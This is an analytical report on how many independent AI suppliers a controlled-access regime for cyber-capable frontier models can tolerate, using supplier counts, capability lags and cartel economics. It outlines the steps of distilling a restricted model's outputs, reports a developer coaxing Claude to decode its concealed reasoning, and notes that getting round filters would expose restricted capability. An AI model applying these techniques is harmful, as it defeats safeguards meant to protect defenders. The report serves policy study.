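# How many independent suppliers a controlled-access regime for frontier AI can tolerate

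## What a controlled-access regime is and when it has failed

A controlled-access regime is one in which AI developers give a dangerous capability only to users they have vetted. Developers may agree on the restrictions together, or each may restrict its own models independently. The regime is meant to give people who protect software, power grids or public health time to work with the capability before people who would misuse it can. It applies to frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran such a regime for models that find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks.

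A supplier is any organisation that can produce a model above the restricted level and decide who gets it. No supplier controls what the others do, and the protection lasts only while all of them restrict access. So both the number of suppliers and what each would gain by lifting its restrictions matter.

### Closed models, open weights and the problem of recall

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers or a cloud partner's, and users reach the model only through an interface. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some, close accounts, or switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer after a US government order, as the British defence think tank RUSI recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

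The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing its weights. Anyone can then download it, run the model on their own machines and train it further. The developer cannot recall the model, because deleting the original does not delete other people's copies, and anyone who holds a copy can upload it again. The filters that screen requests to a closed model run on the developer's servers, so they are not included in the file, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

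Structured access is a middle option between publishing a model and withholding it. People use the model through a channel the developer controls, under conditions about who they are and what they do with it, and never receive the weights. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) credits the framework to Toby Shevlane. In staged release, a related idea, a developer widens access step by step and examines the effects of each step before taking the next. OpenAI set the precedent in 2019, when it published versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, in phases to give "people time to assess the properties of these models".

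### How the present schemes work

OpenAI started its current scheme in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the scheme was meant to address the problem that honest and hostile requests can be identically worded. A programmer who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code may want to fix them or to break in. A filter that checks only the request has to block both uses or help both. Checking who is asking adds information that the request lacks. By April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them.

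*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) gives two examples of how a user's access level changes what the model will do. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, while the same model with trusted access writes and documents the exploit. The user then asks to run the exploit against a live server. The trusted-access version also refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group under stronger verification, carries out the request.

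On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of severe and previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. As *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out, it gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners were to use the model for defensive work and, as far as they could, share what they learned. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text used to measure usage) of input and $125 per million of output.

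In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It chose them based on the harm that could follow if their code were compromised. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack would affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

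In that announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse, which a general release would need. Seven days later it began general sales of Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguard sufficient.

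In December 2026, Anthropic was still following the pattern set by the June release, selling one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 is open to any paying customer, but when its safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without those safeguards, and is available only to vetted organisations and researchers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both cost the same, $8 and $40 per million tokens, so Mythos buyers need approval but don't pay more.

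Google now has a similar arrangement. Its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders the frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI renamed its scheme Daybreak and split it into tiers. In October, Anthropic similarly moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of a broader Cyber Verification Program.

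| Tier | Who can apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with government photo ID; target of two days for a decision | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users; background checks | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users; review together with the US government | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers |
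| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals; individuals need a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on some general models, though not on the strongest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members with a separate approval | OpenAI's most capable security model |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms for the company's tiers, and a help page that OpenAI keeps up to date sets out the terms for Daybreak. Both companies forbid members from passing raw access on to their own customers.

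OpenAI tested its August models on a set of sensitive requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. On this kind of work, the Blue tier barely differs from the public product. The test counts completed requests, so the results reflect how often each model refuses at least as much as how skilled it is. OpenAI had said in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not meant to be much more capable. By contrast, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats the general model on most cyber tasks.

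In April 2026, only listed members could send questions to Mythos Preview. In December, anyone with a credit card can send questions to the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, and the barrier is a set of filters. If someone finds a reliable way around them, the restricted capability becomes available even though Anthropic never decided to release it.

### One unrestricted supplier is enough

A controlled-access regime is only as strong as its least restrictive capable supplier, because an attacker can choose among suppliers. Suppose ten suppliers have models that can break into a bank. If nine of them vet every user without a mistake and the tenth sells to anybody, the attacker goes to the tenth, and the vetting by the other nine does nothing to stop the attack. An additional supplier therefore cannot strengthen the regime, however careful it is, and a careless one can make the regime useless.

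A developer whose best model falls short of the restricted level does not count as "capable" and can give that model away without harming the regime, until a new version reaches that level. RUSI stresses that how dangerous someone with access is also depends heavily on their skill and the software built around the model. A stolen password or a dishonest member can also leak a capability. A supplier that notices can close the account, but it cannot cut off access to a rival's product.

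Both companies expected this. OpenAI wrote at its launch in February that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available from different providers, including as open weights. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. The restrictions offered defenders a head start, and neither company presented them as permanent.

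*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt et al.) examines why defenders need a controlled-access regime by modelling the contest over a software flaw as a race in rounds. The attacker has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, and can then strike. The defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step per round, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. If every uncertain step has an even chance (a figure chosen only for illustration), the attacker is ready after four rounds on average. The defender ships after seven, when most users are still unprotected. Shipping also helps the attacker a little, because the attacker can compare the old software with the new to work out what the patch repaired.

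In the game-theoretic model, defenders gain from the gap between their AI and the attacker's, not from the level the two share. Giving defenders a better AI model first opens that gap. Giving it to both sides at once leaves the defender with the longer path, and withholding it from both opens no gap. The capability figures came from polling a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than any estimate of its size. The game also contains only one laboratory, whose release policy sets the attacker's capability. If a second laboratory sold an equal model to anyone who wanted it, the gap would close on the day of that sale, whatever the first had planned.

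### Three tests of failure

People who say that a restriction "failed" can mean quite different things. Three tests keep them apart.

1. An unrestricted equivalent exists. Some supplier, anywhere, offers a model at or above the restricted level without vetting its users and without safeguards that work.
2. A participating supplier drops its restrictions. One of the developers that had been holding back stops doing so.
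3. The restriction ends before defenders have finished. Unrestricted access arrives within the required window, W, the time that defenders need for the work the restriction was meant to protect.

A release that causes a regime to fail the first test is a defection, even if the supplier never promised anything. A regime that fails the second test also fails the first, because the supplier that gave up restricting access has become the unrestricted source. The second test is still listed separately because a member that changes its mind and an outsider that catches up require different remedies. Only the third test tracks harm.

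Each needs some care. The first has to compare rivals with the restricted model as it stood when the restriction began. A rival that matches Mythos Preview as it stood in April 2026 has ended the restriction on that level of capability, even if Mythos 5.2 is far ahead by then. Judging a match is also difficult. Anthropic publishes a comparison in which Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on a test of cyber operations and GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%, but notes that each laboratory's score rests on its own set of tasks.

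On the second test, access can widen without restrictions being dropped. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 and then merged into a programme that takes applications from individuals, but at each step somebody still checked who was requesting access. The public sale of Fable also passes, but only if its safeguards hold, which an assessor has to test rather than rely on the developer's announcement.

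The third test requires someone to define "finished". Finding flaws is quicker than verifying, disclosing and patching them. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to those later steps.

A regime can fail one test and pass another, as a hypothetical case shows. On 1 January, a developer finishes a model that can find flaws in the software of hospital infusion pumps, and gives only the pump manufacturers access. They need two months to find the flaws, four to write and test the patches, and three to get them installed, so W is nine months. On 1 November, a foreign company that never joined the scheme publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Nobody can recall the weights, so the regime has permanently failed the first test. It passes the third test by a month, because the pumps are already patched against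 the flaws the model can find. If the foreign company had published on 1 June, before the patches were finished, the regime would have failed both tests.

Both versions had the same number of suppliers but differed in the lag, the time between a closed model's first appearance and the release of an open-weight model of equal capability. The lag was ten months in one version and five in the other. A longer window, W, would have done the same damage as a shorter lag. Incentives matter just as much. A dozen suppliers may keep the restriction in place for years if each earns more by vetting its customers, but a single supplier that profits from giving its model away can end it in a week. The number of suppliers that a regime can tolerate therefore depends on their incentives, the lag and the window. In the case of Mythos, Anthropic's own early estimates were already in tension. In April it thought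 that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, but by June it estimated that its rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months.

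## Counting the suppliers that can act independently

A list of AI companies is a poor guide to how many could end a restriction, because some will not reach the restricted capability in time, some share an owner, and one government may control several. The nominal number of suppliers is the number of organisations that can produce a model above the restricted level within the required window. The effective number is the number of separate release decisions among them, counting suppliers that must act together as one. If eight companies can build the model but five of them need the same ministry's consent to release it, the nominal number is eight and the effective number is four.

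### Four questions to ask of each organisation

1. Can it reach the restricted capability within the required window? If not, leave it out.
2. Does it make its own release decision? If a parent company decides, count the parent.
3. Does one government bind it together with others? Merge them only if that government can stop each of them from releasing, and would.
4. Does it depend on a rival's outputs, chips or cloud? Merge the two only if the rival could use that dependence to block a release.

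The US government has already intervened with Anthropic, through its order in June. According to the investor Tunguz, OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. An assessor could therefore treat the American developers of closed models as a single decision-maker. But the White House framework for reviewing such models is voluntary, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that it did not cover open models. An American company that publishes its weights needs to be counted separately.

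AI companies often depend on a rival, but this rarely gives the rival a veto. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a notice about the company's compute deal with SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. SpaceX could withdraw that capacity and make a model harder to serve, but Anthropic would still decide who may use it. In November, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of coding tools, OpenAI cut Cursor off. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, Tunguz noted, and Anthropic raised Cursor's allocation the same day. A company with a second provider keeps most of its freedom, and one that has already published its weights no longer needs a provider, because other people can run the model.

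### Distillation and what it makes a follower depend on

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. A developer goes about it roughly like this:

1. It collects a large set of prompts in areas where its own model is weak, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally along with the reasoning that led to them.
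3. It throws out or cleans up the faulty answers.
4. It trains the student to produce the saved text in response to the same prompts, adjusting the student's weights as it goes.

The developer never sees the teacher's weights. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and train the student on the grades, which Anthropic accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing with Claude.

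*The Distillation Game* (2026) tests the effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that initially solved under 1% of a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score to 3.4%, while training on worked solutions from commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI raised it to 52–55%. On a harder set, answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and worked solutions raised it to only 12–16%. The gain depends heavily on the task, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about models near the frontier.

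Developers of closed models try to hide the reasoning because it is so useful. Claude, for example, returns a coded reference instead of its raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot saved those references and got Claude to turn them back into full text in new sessions.

A follower that relies on distillation must wait until it can query the leader's model, so restricting the strongest model also slows the competitors who might later undercut the restriction. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not on general sale. But anyone can buy Fable, the filtered version, and Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capability even from exchanges that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries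 over. Filters that block questions about hacking would not prevent this.

Once the follower has saved the leader's outputs and trained a model on them, the leader also has no say in what the follower does with that model, including whether it publishes the weights. Distillation therefore affects whether the follower becomes a supplier within the window, but it is not a reason to count the follower and the leader as one supplier.

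Cutting off American models would not end distillation either, because the followers can now distill from one another's models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, lawfully used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi to make its own model, Inkling. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that strong open models remove the need to use Claude or GPT as the teacher.

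### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced accounts through network addresses and request data, some of which matched senior staff at Moonshot. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published its report. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. By September Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges between May and July, and it counted 23 million for Moonshot over the same months.

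Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime. He said the whole industry distils models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted researchers who saw no evidence for the charge. The timing is a fair point about Fable, although Fable had also been on sale briefly in June. The dates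 don't rule out the claim that Moonshot had been collecting outputs from older Claude models for months. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reported that the Chinese side insisted the country's AI sector had progressed independently.

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Anthropic has published far more detail, but outsiders still cannot check its logs. Even a correct count of exchanges measures how much text a developer collected, not how much its model improved.

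### Can followers keep up?

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, examines whether trailing developers can make up a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and considers three ways they might. It uses a tenfold gap because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Followers could invent better methods faster than the leaders, but Epoch doubts it, since testing new methods takes a lot of computing power and richer companies can pay more for researchers. Followers could also copy the leaders' methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months. But the copier still has to run a new training job that takes perhaps three months, and the leaders can copy too. Distillation looked more promising because it helps followers more than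 leaders. Epoch roughly estimates that it lets a follower get several times more out of its computing power. About 4 billion tokens of text were enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Epoch concluded that all this narrows a tenfold gap without closing it, but acknowledged that the evidence is patchy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports that conclusion, reporting that the share of frontier performance explained by computing power rose over time from 77% to 88%. Sequoia Capital also attributes part of Chinese developers' lead in open models to their researchers and their own strong base models. Distillation probably explains a meaningful part of the catch-up but not most of it, though nobody has measured the share.

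Epoch asked whether followers can compete at the frontier, but a follower can end a restriction just by reaching the capability level at which it was imposed. Even a supplier that never overtakes anyone can therefore end each restriction a few months after it begins.

### The suppliers in late 2026

The table compares suppliers by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and adjusts for their difficulty. "Months behind" is the time from the first release, by anyone, of a model with at least the same score to the release of the supplier's scored model. Most scores come from the data Epoch AI published with its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), is the source of the Fable 5 score and the preliminary Kimi K3 score. Mythos Preview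 is absent from the comparison because Epoch had not scored it.

| Supplier | Recent leading model | Weights | Jurisdiction | Scored model, release and ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Closed | US | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 160 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 series | Closed | US | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026: 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 4 series | Closed | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026: 156.6 | 0 |
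| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | US | Muse Spark, April 2026: 155.1 | 2.0 |
| SpaceX's AI division | Grok series | Closed | US | Grok 4, July 2025: 147.4 | Score too old to use |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open | China | Kimi K3, July 2026: 155.5 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 | Some open, some closed | China | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, April 2026: 150.2 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | China | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025: 146.5 | 7.5 |
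| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Open | China | GLM-5.1, April 2026: 149.9 | 8.0 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | Open | US | No score | Unknown |

The lags in the last column are less precise than they look. Alibaba's and Z.ai's scores differ by about a fifth of a point, but their lags differ by three months because the frontier moved in a jump and one model scored just above GPT-5 and the other just below. A typical score also has an uncertainty range about ten points wide.

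A general index can also mislead about a particular danger. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model matched a US model from the previous December in overall ability and one from February in cyber ability. Z.ai was therefore six months behind overall but four months behind in cyber, the field that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict.

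An open model's licence can still impose conditions. Tunguz reported that Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires hosting companies with over $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review before they use the model commercially. A criminal who has a copy of the model has no reason to follow such terms.

MiniMax is also worth watching because, according to TechInformed, it had a top-15 model on one popular leaderboard in February. That ranking is far from enough to show that MiniMax can match Mythos Preview.

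### How the threshold and the deadline change the count

In CAISI's tests, the number of suppliers depends heavily on the threshold an assessor sets, and also on the choice of test. ExploitBench, one of these tests, gives a model a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 21%. At a threshold of 20%, all three developers count as suppliers. At 30% Z.ai drops out, and at 50% only Anthropic is left. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Mythos Preview 66%, so a threshold of 60% leaves two suppliers. On graduate-level science questions, every model CAISI compared scored above 90%, including one from DeepSeek, so the test barely separates them.

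The count depends just as much on the date. One possible bar is the level of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, which scaling01 estimates at 161 on the ECI. Extending each company's trend, scaling01 expects Moonshot to reach that level on about 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on about 31 December, close to nine months after the restriction began. The 90% ranges are about seven to ten and a half months for Moonshot and about seven to twelve and a half months for Z.ai.

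Nobody has published such forecasts for the other followers, but rough estimates are possible. Meta was 5.9 points short in April. At OpenAI's rate of improvement, 14.3 points a year, it would have made up the shortfall in about five months, by September. Alibaba was 10.8 points short and, at Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, would make up the shortfall in late January 2027. These rates are probably generous, since scaling01 identified Moonshot and Z.ai as the fastest-improving Chinese developers.

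In the next table, the lower figure in each range includes only suppliers for which there is direct evidence or a published forecast. The higher figure also includes suppliers that would arrive if they kept pace.

| Months allowed | Suppliers | Nominal number | Effective number if the US government binds all US suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2026) | Anthropic; perhaps OpenAI | 1 to 2 | 1 |
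| 8 (December 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; perhaps Meta, SpaceX, Z.ai | 3 to 6 | 1 to 2 |
| 12 (April 2027) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Z.ai; perhaps Meta, SpaceX, Alibaba, DeepSeek | 5 to 9 | 3 to 5 |

Google is in the December row because it already vets the users who get Gemini 4 without cyber guardrails, which is weaker evidence than a test score. Z.ai is a "perhaps" because the evidence on GLM-5.3 conflicts. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. That lag, counted back from the model's August release, puts it short of Mythos Preview.

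If the Chinese government also bound its own developers, the effective number in April 2027 would be two, however many companies had caught up. The effective number would equal the nominal one if neither government bound anyone. A reasonable estimate for a twelve-month window is five nominal suppliers and either three or five effective ones, depending on whether the US government would stop an American company from dropping its restrictions. Five is the safer figure to plan with because, although the June order showed that the US government can act, a voluntary framework does not commit it to acting next time.

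### Common errors

Counting brands overstates the number of independent suppliers. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM models, so all three names refer to one supplier. Cursor has announced its own large model, but SpaceX has bought Cursor, so the two probably don't make decisions independently.

Firms that only fine-tune or host someone else's model also inflate the count. Epoch's data list Kimi K2.5 a second time as run by the hosting company Fireworks, which adds another place to get the model but not another developer. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, firms that only host or fine-tune them would have nothing newer to offer. A firm that fine-tunes should be counted if its own training raises a model above the restricted level, which becomes easier as open models approach that level. Thinking Machines differs from these firms because it can decide for itself what to publish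 next, even though Inkling drew on Kimi.

Ignoring unreleased models, by contrast, makes the count too low. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it, according to scaling01, who cites the company's documentation. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. A supplier with an unreleased model can defect as soon as it chooses to, while a count based on public releases still shows it as months away from being able to.

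## Working out whether each supplier gains by leaving

About five organisations will probably be able to match Mythos Preview by April 2027. Whether one of them ends the restriction depends partly on how much it earns while the restriction holds and how much it would earn by breaking it.

Economists have long studied a similar choice in price cartels. The firms in a cartel agree, openly or tacitly, to keep prices high. All of them profit while the agreement lasts, but each could earn more for a while by undercutting the others. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, works out when firms will keep to the agreement. Much of its algebra also applies to suppliers of restricted AI models, with selling to unvetted customers taking the place of undercutting the cartel price. Some of it doesn't, and the differences mostly make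 a controlled-access regime more fragile than a cartel.

### The basic calculation

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and share a profit of 100 a year, so each earns 100/n for every year it stays in the agreement. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes all the customers and earns the whole 100, but only for one year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit after that.

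Money next year is worth less than money now. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit received one period later. At an interest rate of 11% a year, δ is about 0.9. A patient firm has a δ near 1. Staying in the agreement for good is therefore worth

(100/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (100/n) / (1 − δ),

while leaving is worth 100. Staying pays at least as much if 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, which rearranges to

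**δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.**

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which staying is worth at least as much as leaving. It is 0.50 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.90 for ten. If δ is 0.8 and there are four firms, staying is worth 125 to each and leaving is worth 100, so they stay. With five firms, the two are worth the same. With six, staying is worth only 83, so a firm leaves. An extra firm strengthens the incentive to leave because it reduces what each member earns by staying and adds to the customers a defector can take from the rest. The size of the market doesn't affect the comparison, since doubling the 100 to 200 doubles the value of both staying and leaving.

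Firms usually still earn something after the agreement collapses, so the punishment for defecting is milder than if they earned nothing. Let C be a firm's yearly profit inside the agreement, D its profit in the year it defects and P its yearly profit after the collapse. The critical discount factor is then (D − C) / (D − P). For four firms, C is 25 and D is 100, so the critical discount factor is 0.75 if P is 0, as before, and 0.83 if P is 10. If P is above C, the critical discount factor is above 1 and even a perfectly patient firm would defect, because it is better off without the agreement.

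A supplier that only just gains by staying is less likely to stay than the formula suggests. In theory, it matters only whether a firm's δ is above the threshold, not by how much. But Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, had pairs of people play two versions of a pricing game, and they defected significantly more often in the version with the higher threshold, even though δ was high enough in both to make cooperation more profitable.

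### Unequal shares

A firm with a share s of the profit earns 100 × s a year by staying, and by the same steps it stays if δ ≥ 1 − s. The threshold is 0.60 for a firm with a 40% share and 0.95 for one with a 5% share. Small firms leave first because they give up little profit and can gain almost the whole market. At a δ of 0.9, every firm with less than a tenth of the profit leaves.

One departure is enough to end a controlled-access regime, so whether it holds depends on the supplier with the smallest share. Suppose five suppliers receive 45%, 30%, 15%, 7% and 3% of the profit from the restricted capability. Their patience thresholds are 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97, and the regime holds only if every supplier meets its own threshold. If they split the profit equally, each threshold would be 0.80. An equal split is the best case because it makes the smallest share as large as possible.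 The 1 − 1/n formula therefore gives the most favourable threshold for any number of suppliers, and real groups need more patience than it implies.

Ivaldi and colleagues caution that firms rarely have unequal shares by chance. Usually one has lower costs or a better product, so a small share is partly a result of such differences. A supplier with 3% of the restricted market because it arrived last month may expect 20% next year, and the calculation should include that expectation.

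### How long a defector profits

Rivals need time to notice a defection and respond. Suppose the defector keeps the whole market for L years before its profit ends. Leaving is then worth 100 × (1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ), and staying pays if

**δ^L ≥ 1 − s.**

For two equal firms, this formula is the same as a result from Ivaldi and colleagues, who assumed that firms could change their prices only at intervals. The next table applies the formula to different delays.

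| Time a defector profits (L) | Smallest share that stays, yearly δ of 0.9 | Most equal firms, δ of 0.8 | Most equal firms, δ of 0.9 | Most equal firms, δ of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6% | 18 | 38 | 78 |
| 6 months | 5.1% | 9 | 19 | 39 |
| 1 year | 10% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 years | 19% | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 years | 27.1% | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The delay before rivals respond matters at least as much as patience. At a δ of 0.9, an agreement can hold 38 equal firms together if rivals respond within a quarter, but only 5 if they take two years.

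Secrecy lengthens L. George Stigler made this point about cartels in 1964, and Edward Green and Robert Porter turned it into a formal model twenty years later. Ivaldi and colleagues explain a simple version with two firms, each of which can see only its own sales. In some periods demand vanishes by chance, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether there was no demand or its rival cheated. If it always assumed there was no demand, the rival could cheat freely. So it has to start a price war after every period without sales, even when nobody cheated, and keep the war going long enough to make cheating unprofitable. These wars make the agreement less valuable. If demand vanishes in a fifth of periods, the two firms need a δ of at least 0.625 instead of 0.50, and if it vanishes in more than half of them, no agreement can last.

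Publishing a model's weights is a public act, so rivals detect that kind of defection within hours. A supplier of a closed model can cheat less visibly by accepting customers with flimsy paperwork or exempting a large buyer from the usual checks. Other suppliers would see only that somebody had used a restricted capability in an attack, which could also happen if someone stole a password, so L could easily be many months.

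The agreement is also less valuable to a supplier if it is likely to end anyway. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a newcomer that appears at random, sells at cost for one period and disappears. If it appears half the time, the δ that two firms need to sustain the agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Open weights threaten the agreement more than that newcomer because they don't disappear. Suppose there is an even chance each year that an outsider publishes an equivalent model and permanently wipes out the restricted market. A supplier with a yearly δ of 0.9 should then use 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 instead. If a defector could profit for only three months, the largest group of equal firms that could sustain the agreement would fall from 38 to 5. If it could profit for a year, even two firms would be too many. If rivals catch up as quickly as Anthropic forecast in June 2026, suppliers that care only about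 profit would have little future profit to lose by leaving.

Market growth has the opposite effect, since it makes tomorrow's profit bigger than today's. Growth at a yearly rate g is equivalent to multiplying δ by 1 + g, so 10% growth raises a δ of 0.8 to 0.88. But Ivaldi and colleagues note that growing markets tend to attract new firms, which may cancel the benefit.

### Agreements that leave some firms out

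Many real cartels never included every supplier. Economists call a partial cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and his co-authors set out these conditions in 1983.

Ten years earlier, Reinhard Selten had published *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many*, on why large groups fail to include everyone. A simplified calculation shows where the four comes from. In it, cartel members commit to a joint level of output, outsiders then choose their own, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If a cartel of every firm would earn 100, a single firm that stays out earns 25, because the members hold back output to support the price while it sells as much as it likes. Four firms in a full cartel earn 25 each, so none gains by staying out. Five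 would earn only 20 each, so one of them does better outside. The other four can still hold together, because each earns 12.5 and would earn only 11.1 if it left too.

A cartel of four with one firm outside still works, whereas a controlled-access regime in that position would already have failed.

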